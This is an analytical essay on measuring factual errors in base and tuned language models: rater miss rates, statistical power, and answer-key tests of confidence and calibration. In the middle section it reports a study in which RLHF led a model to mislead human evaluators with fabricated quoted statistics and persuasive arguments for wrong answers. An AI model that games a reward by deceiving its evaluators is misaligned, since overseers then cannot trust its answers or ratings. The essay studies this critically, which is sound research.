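A majority vote among three raters catches 90% of errors if each rater independently catches 80%, but only 10% if each catches 20%, because two raters then rarely notice the same error. In the second case, it works better to send every answer that any rater flags to an adjudicator, since at least one rater would notice 49% of the errors. Extra raters help less if some errors are hard for everyone to see.

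Language models used as judges can make the same mistakes too. Two judges in *CulturalRiddles* agreed closely on which answers were correct, but they shared about two-thirds of their errors. Each rejected 25% to 29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one. Adding a second judge like these would miss most of the first one's mistakes.

### How large a difference a study can detect

Even perfect raters can't reveal a small difference between two models from a small sample. Suppose each model answers n prompts, one label decides whether each answer contains an error, and the average error rate is p. The smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

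2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n).

With an error rate of 25%, the detectable difference between two models is 17 percentage points for 100 answers per model and 5 points for 1,000. Halving it takes four times as many answers. Giving both models the same prompts makes smaller differences detectable if the models tend to fail on the same prompts. By the same calculation, confirming the 8-point gap between the largest base and tuned GPT-3 on XSUM would have taken up to 480 articles instead of 100.

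Published analyses of statistical power reach similar conclusions. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that under typical conditions, the common design of three workers rating 100 items is too small to reliably detect differences between models of less than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) found that the usual 50 to 100 summaries reliably separate only systems that differ by more than 5 points on ROUGE-1 recall, a measure of word overlap.

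Adding raters reduces only part of the noise. If A is the variance between answers and R is the variance between raters judging the same answer, a model's average score from n answers with m raters each has a variance of

(A + R/m)/n.

Adding raters per answer does not reduce A/n, so collecting new answers often helps more than collecting more labels for existing ones. The best balance also depends on the measure. In simulations for *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), more items helped most when measuring how often one model beat the other, but more ratings per item helped most when measuring average error. With 1,000 items, the average-error measure needed at least 25 raters to reach significance.

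The formula also treats each rating as independent, but a strict rater is strict on every answer. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for this, and on one dataset the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100. Having the same people rate both models reduces this problem, since a rater who is equally strict with both favours neither.

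Missed errors raise the required sample further. If 40% of one model's answers and 20% of another's contain an error, perfect raters would need about 80 answers per model to detect the difference. Raters who catch only a fifth of the errors and raise no false alarms would measure rates of 8% and 4%, and would need about 550 answers per model.

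## Whether raters miss more errors in tuned models' answers

If raters miss more of a tuned model's errors than of its base model's, they can report a difference that doesn't exist. Let e be the true share of answers that contain an error, s the share of those answers that raters catch, and f the share of error-free answers that they wrongly flag. The error rate they measure is then

e·s + (1 − e)·f.

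Suppose that 40% of each model's answers contain an error and that raters wrongly flag 5% of the correct answers. If raters catch 80% of the base model's faulty answers, its measured error rate is 35%. If they catch only 60% of the tuned model's, its measured rate is 27%. Tuning then appears to have cut the error rate by 8 percentage points, although the true rate is 40% for both models.

False alarms can have the same effect, because a rater may mark a base model's output as false when it is only off topic. If 40% of each model's answers contain errors, and raters catch 80% of these but wrongly flag 15% of the base model's error-free answers and 5% of the tuned model's, the measured error rates are 41% for the base model and 35% for the tuned model. If raters also catch only 60% of the tuned model's errors, its measured rate falls to 27%.

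Collecting more answers doesn't remove this bias. Agreement statistics don't reveal it either, because raters who all trust confident prose will agree. To correct for it, researchers would need to know s and f separately for each model. No study appears to have measured them for a base model and its tuned version, so the evidence is indirect.

### Assertive and cautious answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether the tone of an answer affects how many errors people find in it. They had five tuned models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. In some prompts they asked the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", in others to be cautious and uncertain, and in others to use either simple or complex language. Crowdworkers, who didn't see these instructions, marked whether each answer contained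 a factual error. The researchers then checked 300 of the answers themselves.

The table shows the share of answers that each group marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals. The last column gives the crowdworkers' figure divided by the researchers'.

| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
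| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

If the researchers' labels are right and their subset was typical, the ratio is an upper limit on s, because some of the crowdworkers' flags may have been false alarms. The crowdworkers would then have caught at most about a fifth of the faulty answers in the models' normal style and a tenth of the assertive ones.

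Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers and the most in the cautious ones, while the researchers found the fewest in the cautious answers, which tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. A model that became more assertive through tuning could therefore make more errors and still get a lower measured error rate. If tuning taught a model to hedge, raters could count errors it hadn't made.

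The researchers' sample was small. If they divided the 300 answers evenly among the five styles, each of their percentages comes from about 60 answers, and the difference between 24.6% and 12.5% could be due to chance. The evidence that crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive text is somewhat stronger. The crowdworkers' figure was 22 points below the researchers' for assertive answers and 5 points below for cautious ones, and the difference between those shortfalls is a little over two standard errors.

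Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own labels are "not strictly an unbiased set of ratings". They knew what they were testing and could not be blinded to an answer's tone, so they may have searched harder for errors in answers that sounded too sure.

The crowdworkers were told to check facts with Wikipedia or Google, but had little reason to spend long on it. They earned 60 pence per pair of answers, and median pay was over £13 an hour, which suggests that a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time, a worker had to read the prompt and both answers and check each answer for seven kinds of error. One model's recipe for sloe gin listed "500g of sloes (prune plums)". Sloes and prune plums are different fruits, but a worker in a hurry could easily miss this in a fluent list of ingredients. Workers also agreed less about factuality than about any other error type (an AC1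 of 0.64).

How the researchers combined ratings probably lowered the crowdworkers' figures further. In the first of their two experiments, they collected four ratings per answer and used the most common label, and they describe the style experiment's setup as similar. If four people each independently catch 30% of errors, using the most common label catches about 22%, counting a tie as half a catch.

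The first experiment also provides some evidence about false alarms. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant but no more likely to be false than any others, and the instructions told workers to judge relevance and accuracy separately. Workers still marked them as factually wrong more often. The researchers suspect that people first form a general impression of an answer, which then affects how they judge each type of error.

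A base model that drifts away from a question produces something similar, so f is probably higher for base models' outputs than for tuned models'. But all the models in the study were tuned, and an answer to a different prompt is a more extreme mismatch than most drift.

Preference training could make models more assertive, because people seem to like assertive answers. The ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues estimated that, of the error types, refusals lowered an answer's quality score the most and factual errors lowered it much less. A reward model trained on such scores would reward assertiveness more than accuracy.

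Llama 2 Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same level of quality. Cohere had also trained Command on preference scores, but not with the same kind of reinforcement learning. The two companies' models differ in many other ways, so the researchers call this result preliminary and suggest repeating the test with models tuned from the same base model.

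### The same model before and after preference training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made a more direct comparison in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave a model questions from QuALITY, a reading test with long passages, and had it choose between two answers and argue for its choice. They first tuned a Llama 2 model on people's answers and arguments with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then trained it further with reinforcement learning in two separate runs. The reward model in one run imitated people's judgements of answers and arguments for this task. The other run used a reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' replies.

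The researchers hired 35 evaluators through Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. The group had started at 45, but the researchers dropped those who did badly in a practice round, especially people who simply agreed with the model. The evaluators judged answers to 250 questions without knowing whether an answer came from before or after the reinforcement learning. They could read the passage while judging and had three minutes per answer. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one.

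| | Task-specific reward | Chatbot Arena reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers approved | 41.0% before, 65.1% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| All answers misjudged | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 40.8% before, 48.2% after |
| Change in share of all answers approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points |

The figures for wrong answers cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in accuracy don't affect them. Accuracy also barely improved. In the formula, s fell from 59% to 35% with the task-specific reward and from 53% to 30% with the other. Using 59% and 35% in the example at the start of this section, the measured error rate would fall from 27% to 17% with no change in the number of errors.

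After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, the evaluators judged its answers less accurately than chance. They also approved correct answers less often. The table implies a drop of about 10 points, if half of the model's answers were correct both before and after training. The model's arguments therefore seem to have made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart, as well as making wrong ones more convincing. With the Chatbot Arena reward, the same calculation gives almost no change in the approval of correct answers.

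These results are unlikely to be due to chance. The rates for wrong answers come from roughly 100 questions per reward, so a rise of 24 points is about 3.5 standard errors. Between 71% and 76% of the evaluators made more mistakes on the answers produced after reinforcement learning.

The evaluators used their full three minutes both before and after tuning, so they weren't simply putting in less effort. But the passages average about 5,000 tokens, perhaps 3,750 words, which would take 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. In three minutes, an evaluator could read about a fifth of the passage and had to rely on the model's argument for the rest.

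Wen and colleagues found that before reinforcement learning, the model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which is easy to spot. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent and the made-up evidence was more believable. One question was about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals. The earlier model's argument for the wrong answer, that publishers would gain money, used general reasoning. The later model's argument for the same answer used economic statistics presented as quotations, which the researchers describe as fabricated. The statistics concerned gains to national economies, so they wouldn't have supported the answer even if they had been genuine, but an evaluator approved the answer and cited them as the reason.

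In a further test, the researchers rewarded the model only for choosing the correct answer. Accuracy rose, and approval of wrong answers increased much less than with either reward model. Evaluators often chose "unsure" because this training had not improved the arguments. Rewarding models for sounding right therefore seems a more likely cause of the missed errors than reinforcement learning in general.

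The comparison began with a model that had already gone through SFT, so it isolates preference training and provides no evidence about whether people miss more errors in an SFT model's answers than in a base model's. It also tests reading, since the correct answer depends on the passage, and an error here means a wrong choice between two options.

### A flaw in the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later raised serious doubts about how typical this result is. They inspected the original code and found that the model had little opportunity to learn to answer correctly. The code cut each story off after about 480 tokens. They had GPT-4o compare the cut stories with the full ones, and it rated 86% to 89% of the cut versions as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward models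 were not given the story at all, so they could only reward arguments for how they sounded.

When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, the model chose the same letter for about 98% of the questions, effectively guessing and then arguing for its guess.

They then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. This required a newer version of Llama that could process longer texts, and they also had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it fell from about 52% to 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell while the reward rose, so the new model or prompts also made some difference.

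The original researchers replied that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document, and that widely used training software commonly cuts off long inputs. Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper mentions neither choice and presents the training as standard practice. It seems fair to treat the experiment as evidence of what happens when a reward can't depend on the truth. This is an extreme version of a real problem, since people who rank replies can check only some facts.

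Evaluators approved far more of the wrong answers after this training. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the study, so that result stands. It is still unknown whether evaluators would do the same if the model were trained with the full story.

Even if raters missed a larger share of a tuned model's errors, they could miss fewer errors in total because the model makes fewer. For example, if accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, as in the corrected setup, and raters' approval of wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original one, the errors they missed per 100 answers would fall from 24 to 20. The errors they caught would fall from 27 to 8. Ignoring false alarms, the ratings would then overstate the improvement, showing a 69% drop in errors when the true drop was 45%.

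### Wrong answers in place of non-answers

Even if s stays the same, tuning can also increase the number of errors that people miss, if the model starts giving wrong answers where it previously gave no answer. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. These include nine pairs of a base model and its tuned version, six from BLOOM and three from Llama 2. The tuned BLOOM models had only supervised training on many tasks, while the tuned Llama 2 models also had RLHF.

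The researchers used five sets of tasks: addition, anagrams, questions about the locations and sizes of cities, science questions, and practical jobs such as reformatting a list. They tried 15 phrasings for each set and collected about 4.2 million answers, which a program sorted into correct, incorrect and avoidant.

Tuned models gave both more correct and more incorrect answers than base models because they avoided far fewer questions. The "avoidant" category includes refusals and expressions of doubt, but also text that isn't an answer at all, which base models tended to produce.

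Zhou and colleagues measure the change by the number of incorrect answers as a share of incorrect answers and abstentions combined. In the invented example from the first section, this share is 42% for the base model, which gave 25 incorrect answers and 35 abstentions, and 89% for the tuned model, which gave 40 and 5. If raters missed 20% of both models' incorrect answers, they would miss 5 of the base model's and 8 of the tuned model's. If they missed 40% of the tuned model's, they would miss 16. Raters are unlikely to mistake a page of unrelated questions for a fact, but they could mistake a plausible but wrong name or number for one.

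The prompts probably made the base models look more avoidant than necessary. The researchers used natural questions and instructions of the kind people might type, but they found that some of the base models' abilities appeared only with carefully chosen prompts. One of the pairs of base and tuned models also isn't quite an exact match, because the researchers ran the largest tuned BLOOM model in compressed form.

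They also asked people on the crowdsourcing site Prolific, mostly without special expertise, to label a sample of the answers as correct, incorrect, avoidant or "unsure". These participants often accepted wrong answers as correct, including on questions they could tell were difficult. Such mistakes were rare only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams, where checking is simple. Anyone can compare the letters of an anagram with those of the proposed word, but checking which city within 98 km of Altea has the most people requires a map and population figures.

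The main text presents these mistakes as curves that vary with difficulty and gives no overall percentage. The news site Futurism reported that participants misjudged the accuracy of answers between 10% and 40% of the time. That range can't be used as 1 − s, because it apparently combines wrong answers people accepted with right answers they rejected. According to the study's press release, AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, participants frequently accepted wrong results even though they could say they weren't sure.

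None of these reports gives separate figures for base and tuned models. The human study is good evidence that ordinary people overlook many wrong answers, but weak evidence that tuning makes them overlook more.

The models date from 2020 to 2023. The press release also reports that two 2024 models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still declined to answer too rarely. It mentions no new test of whether people could spot those models' errors.

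### More time, better sources and help from AI

These raters arguably worked under poor conditions. People do much better on the same material with unlimited time, and the correct answers in QuALITY come from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. Careful raters might catch nearly all the errors in both models' answers, in which case any difference in s would hardly matter.

Better conditions seem to help raters catch errors, but it is uncertain how much. In Cecil and Freedman's medical study, the groups that had to find sources caught more errors than the professionals, who didn't have to, but even the best group missed most of the errors. The crowdworkers in the experiment on assertive text were told to search but probably did little searching. Requiring raters to record a source is likely to work better than suggesting they look for one.

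AI can also point out errors that people have missed, as GPT-5 did in the same study. Raters then check a specific objection, which is easier than finding an error themselves. But the AI could introduce a new bias if it found more errors in one model's answers than in the other's.

Warnings are easier to add but seem to do less. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared three ways to discourage people from relying too much on a language model's advice. A disclaimer improved people's decisions about when to rely on the model, but only on questions from a law school admission test. Highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer had the least effect. Leaving the final answer implicit led people to rely more on their own judgement in both tasks, but they took much longer. Participants also tended to gain more confidence when they made the wrong decision about whether to trust the model, so asking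 raters how sure they are may not be a good way to find their mistakes.

Raters may also check less carefully when a model is usually right. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reported that people who trust AI more are less likely to catch costly mistakes, and warned that they might stop checking altogether if it is right often enough. A rater who has just read 30 correct answers has less reason to look up the next one. If tuning makes errors rarer, it could therefore lower s even if each error is no harder to spot. This is plausible, but a news report about everyday use is only weak evidence about paid annotation, where researchers can insert answers with known errors to keep raters alert.

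Better raters don't automatically make the comparison fairer, because the bias depends on the difference between the two values of s. With the same true error rate e and the same false-alarm rate for both models, the false gap is

e × (s for the base model − s for the tuned model).

In the example with an error rate of 40%, raters who catch 80% of the base model's errors and 60% of the tuned model's would produce a false gap of 8 points. If extra time and sources raise these figures to 95% and 90%, the false gap shrinks to 2 points. But if raters use the extra time mainly to find more of the obvious errors, the figures might become 95% and 65%, and the false gap would grow to 12 points.

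### How much of the measured improvement could be missed errors

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of which earlier results could be explained by missed errors. OpenAI's contractors marked made-up information in 41% of GPT-3's outputs and 21% of InstructGPT's. If the true rate was 50% for both, and the contractors wrongly flagged 5% of faithful outputs, they would have caught 77% of GPT-3's faulty outputs and only 37% of InstructGPT's. That 40-point difference is larger than the 24 points Wen and colleagues found after training that rewarded arguments only for how they sounded. A 24-point difference would account for 12 of the 20 points between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. Missed errors could therefore have exaggerated the improvement considerably but are unlikely to have produced all of it.

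In OpenAI's other comparison, contractors found a higher rate of made-up information in answers from InstructGPT than in those from the model with supervised fine-tuning only (17.2% against 7.8%). If preference training makes errors harder to notice, the true increase was probably larger than the contractors measured.

Missed errors are a less plausible explanation for the gap in the independent ratings of news summaries. On CNN/DM, without examples in the prompt, raters labeled 24% of the largest GPT-3's summaries "unfaithful" and 1% of its tuned counterpart's. If 30% of each model's summaries were really unfaithful and there were no false alarms, raters would have caught 80% of GPT-3's unfaithful summaries and about 3% of the tuned model's. It is hard to believe that raters would miss so many of the tuned model's errors in three-sentence summaries with the article at hand. False alarms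 on GPT-3's irrelevant text are a more likely source of bias.

With five examples in the prompt, the gap on XSUM was only 8 points. If 40% of each model's summaries were unfaithful, a 20-point difference in the share of those that raters missed would be enough to produce it. This is another reason to doubt the gap, besides the small number of articles.

Researchers could correct for missed errors by having experts check a random sample of each model's answers slowly and with full access to sources. Comparing the experts' labels with the ordinary raters' would give estimates of s and f for each model. If the ordinary raters measure an error rate of o, the true rate is

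e = (o − f)/(s − f).

For the tuned model in the opening example, this gives (0.27 − 0.05)/(0.60 − 0.05), or 40%. The base model's s of 80% would give 29% instead, so the experts need to check both models' answers.

The correction requires a large sample because it depends heavily on s. If the experts find 50 faulty answers and the ordinary raters caught 30 of them, the estimate of s is 60%, with a standard error of 7 points. Allowing for two standard errors either way, the true error rate could be anywhere from 32% to 54%, even if o and f are known exactly. With 400 faulty answers, the range narrows to 37% to 44%. The experts would have to check about 1,000 answers per model to find that many, and their own labels would then measure the error rate better than the ordinary raters' corrected labels.

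## Tests with answer keys on the same model before and after tuning

Raters may miss more errors in a tuned model's answers than in its base model's. A test with an answer key avoids that problem because a program compares each answer with a list of correct ones. In several recent tests of this kind, the base model recalled more facts than its tuned version. The gap ranges from nothing to 40 percentage points, and in some tests the tuned model is ahead. The result depends partly on how the program processes long answers and scores unanswered questions.

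### What an answer key can and cannot check

When a program checks answers against a key, an assertive tone does not affect the score, and a run of 30 correct answers does not make the checking less careful. Checking also takes little work, so tests can be large. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested each model on 22,267 questions. At that size, a difference of one percentage point in accuracy is about two standard errors. The human ratings of news summaries covered 100 articles per dataset, too few to show whether an 8-point gap was real.

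The main limitation of these tests is that the answers must be short. A key can list the director of a film or the area of a lake, but not every true sentence someone could write in a biography. A model may score well on such questions and still add false details to long answers.

The key can also be wrong or too narrow. Huang, Li and colleagues had two annotators check 500 of the tuned models' confident answers that the program had marked as wrong. The annotators confirmed that 493 were false. The other seven included valid nicknames missing from the key and places given too broadly, such as "Woodstock" for Winston Churchill's birthplace when the key has Blenheim Palace. An error rate of 1.4% hardly matters for models that get about half the questions wrong, but it would matter a lot when comparing two models that both score 98%. The annotators checked only answers marked wrong, so their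 results don't show how often the program marked wrong answers as correct.

Some disputes are about conventions. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* describes a contest in which Denmark is a wrong answer to the question of which countries border Sweden, because only a bridge connects the two countries.

Long replies are also hard to score automatically. If a tuned model is asked for the capital of Australia and replies "The capital is Canberra, not Sydney", a program that requires an exact match with "Canberra" marks the reply wrong. A program that only looks for the word "Canberra" accepts it, but would also accept "Probably Sydney, though some people say Canberra". Tuned models tend to write more around the answer, so exact matching scores them too low, while searching for the word can score them too high.

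Huang, Li and colleagues asked for only the name, stripped openings such as "Sure, the answer is", and looked for any accepted name as a whole word or phrase. One tuned model, Zephyr, still wrote so much that about half of its answers reached the 32-token limit, and about a third did when they doubled the limit. If the name comes after the cut-off, the program marks the answer wrong.

### Accuracy and confidence in five model pairs

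The main comparison by Huang, Li and colleagues covers five pairs of base and tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The questions come from PopQA and TriviaQA. PopQA covers people, places and works in the Wikidata database, many of them obscure, and trivia enthusiasts wrote the questions in TriviaQA. The base models got an instruction and two worked examples before each question. The tuned models got the same instruction in their chat format, without the examples.

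The researchers also measured how confident each model was. If an answer has T tokens and the model gave them the probabilities p₁ to p_T, its confidence is their geometric mean:

confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T).

This confidence can be higher than the probability of the whole answer. In a three-token name, the model might give the first token a probability of 86% and the other two nearly 100%, because they only complete the name. The confidence is then about 95%, even though the model gave other answers a 14% chance. A one-token answer would need a probability of 95% to reach the same confidence.

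To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|.

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. If a model's answers in one bin have an average confidence of 90% and 70% of them are correct, that bin's gap is 0.20. An ECE of 0 means that confidence matches accuracy in every bin, but the model can still be inaccurate. A model that is right half the time and always 50% confident would score 0.

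These are the results in the paper's main table, with the base model's figure first:

| Model | Accuracy | Errors at 95% confidence or more | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 97 → 1,366 | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 50 → 1,768 | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 38 → 596 | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 56 → 560 | 0.017 → 0.264 |
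| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 104 → 2,061 | 0.066 → 0.371 |

Accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points after tuning in every pair, and confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common. The base LLaMA model's confidence was typically within 2 points of its accuracy, while the tuned model's was off by 26 points.

Confident errors increased partly because tuned models are confident more often, including when they are right. The base LLaMA model gave 1,444 answers with at least 95% confidence, and the tuned model gave 5,592. The share of these that were wrong rose from 2.6% to 10.7%. Each change is roughly fourfold, and together they produce the 16-fold increase. Correct confident answers also rose, from 1,406 to 4,996.

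Discarding the least confident fifth of the tuned Mistral-7B's confident answers raised the accuracy of the rest only slightly, from 74.6% to 77.7%. The base model's confident answers were 96% correct. When asked again, the tuned model gave the same wrong answer in 68% of repeated samples, so a check for inconsistent answers would miss many of these errors.

### Conflicting figures within the study

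The fall in accuracy is less certain than it appears in the main table. Huang, Li and colleagues also report results by question set in an appendix, where the tuned model is more accurate than its base model in every pair listed. LLaMA-3.1-8B rises from 32.1% to 42.8% on PopQA and from 48.6% to 62.1% on TriviaQA. Weighted by the number of questions, its accuracy across the two sets rises from 39% to 51%, but in the main table it falls from 55.3% to 45.6%. These results cannot both be right for the same models, questions and prompts.

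The counts of confident errors also differ between tables. For Qwen3-8B, they rise from 50 to 1,768 in the main table but from 92 to 924 in a second table that compares prompts. The second table matches the appendix.

For the base models, the main table seems more believable than the appendix. In the appendix, the base version of Mistral-7B scores 45.1% on TriviaQA. Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2024), in *Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?*, measured 69.9% for the same model with eight examples in the prompt. They may have used a different set of trivia questions, but it's hard to see how that would explain a 25-point difference.

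The appendix's confidence figures are also odd. It reports that the base LLaMA-3.1-8B answered 28% of the PopQA questions with at least 95% confidence, and that its overall accuracy was 32% and its ECE 0.031. These figures can all be true only if the model's average confidence in its other answers was at most about 12%, which is very low for a model that always wrote the most probable token.

These checks support the base models' scores in the main table but do not confirm the tuned models' scores, so the 8-to-11-point fall in accuracy seems uncertain. The increase in confident errors is better supported because it is at least tenfold in all three tables.

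### The same test without the chat format

A tuned model might be overconfident because of the chat format and not because its weights have changed. To test this, Huang, Li and colleagues gave three tuned models the questions as plain text. These are the numbers of confident errors, from the table that compares prompts:

| Model | Base | Tuned, chat format | Tuned, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
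| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

The tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models. Dropping the chat format removed about half of the increase in confident errors for Mistral-7B, two-thirds for Qwen3-8B and 85% for LLaMA-3-8B. These figures do not support the researchers' conclusion that changes to the weights explain most of the increase.

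The plain-text prompt also differed from the base model's prompt, although the paper calls them identical. It contained only the question, without the two examples or the instruction to give just the name. A model not told to be brief may answer in a full sentence, and the confidence measure then averages over words such as "the" and "is". The tuned weights probably contribute to the overconfidence, since the increase was still large without the chat format, but this test cannot show how much.

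### A contest in listing facts

*The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, by Khalil and Mourad, compares weights more cleanly but on a smaller range of facts. It describes their entry in a 2026 contest for models with up to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without searching or further training. The contest covered six kinds of facts, including the areas of lakes and other places, the seating capacities of venues, the winners of awards and the cities where people died. Some questions had many correct answers and some had none. Each answer received an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and ranges from 0 to 1.

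On the 475 test questions, Gemma-3-27B averaged 0.684 as a base model and 0.568 as a tuned model, but the two versions did the task differently. The base model saw several finished examples and then completed sentences such as "The total area of Vygozero is". The tuned model answered through its chat interface, with detailed instructions and a step in which it checked each candidate answer. When Khalil and Mourad ran both versions through the sentence-completion system, the gap shrank from 0.116 to 0.085.

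They repeated this comparison with three other pairs. In a separate test of 100 questions about area, they counted an answer as correct if it was within 5% of the reference figure. For each question, they sampled several answers and took the most common one.

| Model | Area, base | Area, tuned, chat | Area, tuned, completion | Base model's lead on the full task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.085 |
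| Gemma-3-12B | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.085 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.000 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.016 |

The tuned Gemma 3 models did badly on the area questions with either kind of prompt, so the chat format does not explain their low scores. A 30-point gap on 100 questions is about five standard errors. The 8-point gap for Gemma-2-27B is a little over one standard error, and it disappeared on the full task.

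Gemma-2-27B and Gemma-3-27B come from the same company and are about the same size, but tuning lowered one model's scores far more than the other's. The loss must therefore depend on how the developer tuned the model or on how that tuning interacts with the base model. Experiments that change one part of the training at a time are better suited to finding the cause.

The size of the gap also depends on the kind of fact. In the contest entries, the base version of Gemma-3-27B led by 0.203 on areas and 0.156 on seating capacities, where the answers are numbers. It led by only 0.012 on countries' land borders, where both versions scored about 0.95. A model may still recall facts that appear very often in its training text after almost any tuning.

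### Whether the right answer ever appears

When a tuned model gets an answer wrong, it may have lost the fact, or it may still retain the fact but be more likely to give another answer. Khalil and Mourad tried to separate these possibilities by sampling each model 8 to 12 times per question and recording whether the right answer appeared at least once. They call the share of questions with at least one right answer the "ceiling", because no method of choosing among the samples could score higher.

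The ceiling fell from 95% to 69% for Gemma-3-27B and from 84% to 47% for Gemma-3-12B. It fell only from 82% to 77% for Gemma-2-27B and from 90% to 87% for Mistral-Nemo-12B. Khalil and Mourad infer that the tuned Gemma 3 models lost facts, while the other two still produce the right answers but are worse at selecting them.

"Forgot" is a stronger word than the test supports. If a model gives the right answer with probability q each time, the chance that it never appears in n samples is

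(1 − q)ⁿ.

The chance that ten independent samples are all wrong is 3% if the model gives the right answer 30% of the time, and 60% if it does so 5% of the time. A tuned model that shifted most of its probability to one wrong answer could therefore fail the test on many questions without having lost the facts entirely.

Huang, Li and colleagues provide some evidence that this happens. They resampled the tuned Mistral-7B on questions it had got wrong with high confidence. The right answer appeared in 7% of samples at a temperature of 0.7 and in 12% at 1.0 (a higher temperature makes less probable tokens more likely). They also checked how highly the model ranked the first token of the right answer. For its confident errors on TriviaQA, the median rank was 6 out of a vocabulary of about 33,000 tokens. On PopQA, which covers more obscure subjects, it was 42. So the model often had some trace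 of the right answer, especially for better-known facts. Someone who asks only once, though, will notice little difference between a fact the model has lost and one it almost never states.

The area test has other limits. Khalil and Mourad tried several wordings for each model and reported the best one, which they chose using the same 100 questions. This inflates every score, especially for a model whose results vary a lot between wordings. It could plausibly account for an 8-point gap but probably not a 30-point one. The base model did at least as well as the tuned model in all eight comparisons, but these covered only two kinds of facts, both numerical. Tuning may disturb numbers more easily than most other facts, because a small change in what a model has stored gives a different number, while a partly stored name may still be enough to identify the right person.

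### Tests with mixed or opposite results

Tuning does not consistently lower factuality scores on older leaderboards. Hong and colleagues compared seven tuned models with their four base models, scoring each model's factuality as its average result on six tests. The score rose for four tuned models and fell for three. The changes differed widely even between models tuned from the same base model. Mistral's own tuned version of Mistral-7B lost 4.7 points, the largest drop, while OpenHermes, which other developers tuned from the same model, gained 2.0. Meta's chat version of Llama-2-7B gained 2.4 points, while Vicuna, also a tuned Llama-2-7B, gained 11.3, the largest increase.

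These averages combine different abilities. In some tests the model has to recall a fact, while in others it decides whether a statement is true or chooses among the answers to a TruthfulQA question about a common misconception. A model could get better at recognising false statements while getting worse at producing true ones.

Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues ran a similar set of tests on 17 pairs of models. The average for closed-book questions rose in eight pairs and fell in nine, with changes ranging from −6.9 to +5.2 points. They report that tuning helped on TruthfulQA but did not help any model on TriviaQA. This difference doesn't show in the average, which combines three TruthfulQA scores with five scores from tests of recall. For Falcon-7B, the TruthfulQA scores rose by 9.9 points on average and the recall scores fell by 13.0, so the overall average fell by 4.4.

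The individual scores for two of the models show the contrast:

| Test | Falcon-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 8 examples | 58.7 → 39.2 | 63.1 → 39.1 |
| TriviaQA, 64 examples | 59.3 → 40.0 | 55.4 → 39.1 |
| PopQA | 17.5 → 8.7 | 18.2 → 12.0 |
| TruthfulQA, written answers | 25.0 → 38.1 | 40.6 → 59.0 |

The TriviaQA scores require an exact match, so some of the loss could come from correct answers marked wrong for extra words. If so, 64 examples of short answers should have helped more than eight, but the tuned models' scores barely changed. This suggests that the losses were mostly real, unless the examples had no effect on how the tuned models answered. Both models are from 2023 or early 2024, and newer families did better on average. All three Gemma 2 models and both Llama 3 models scored higher on closed-book questions overall after tuning.

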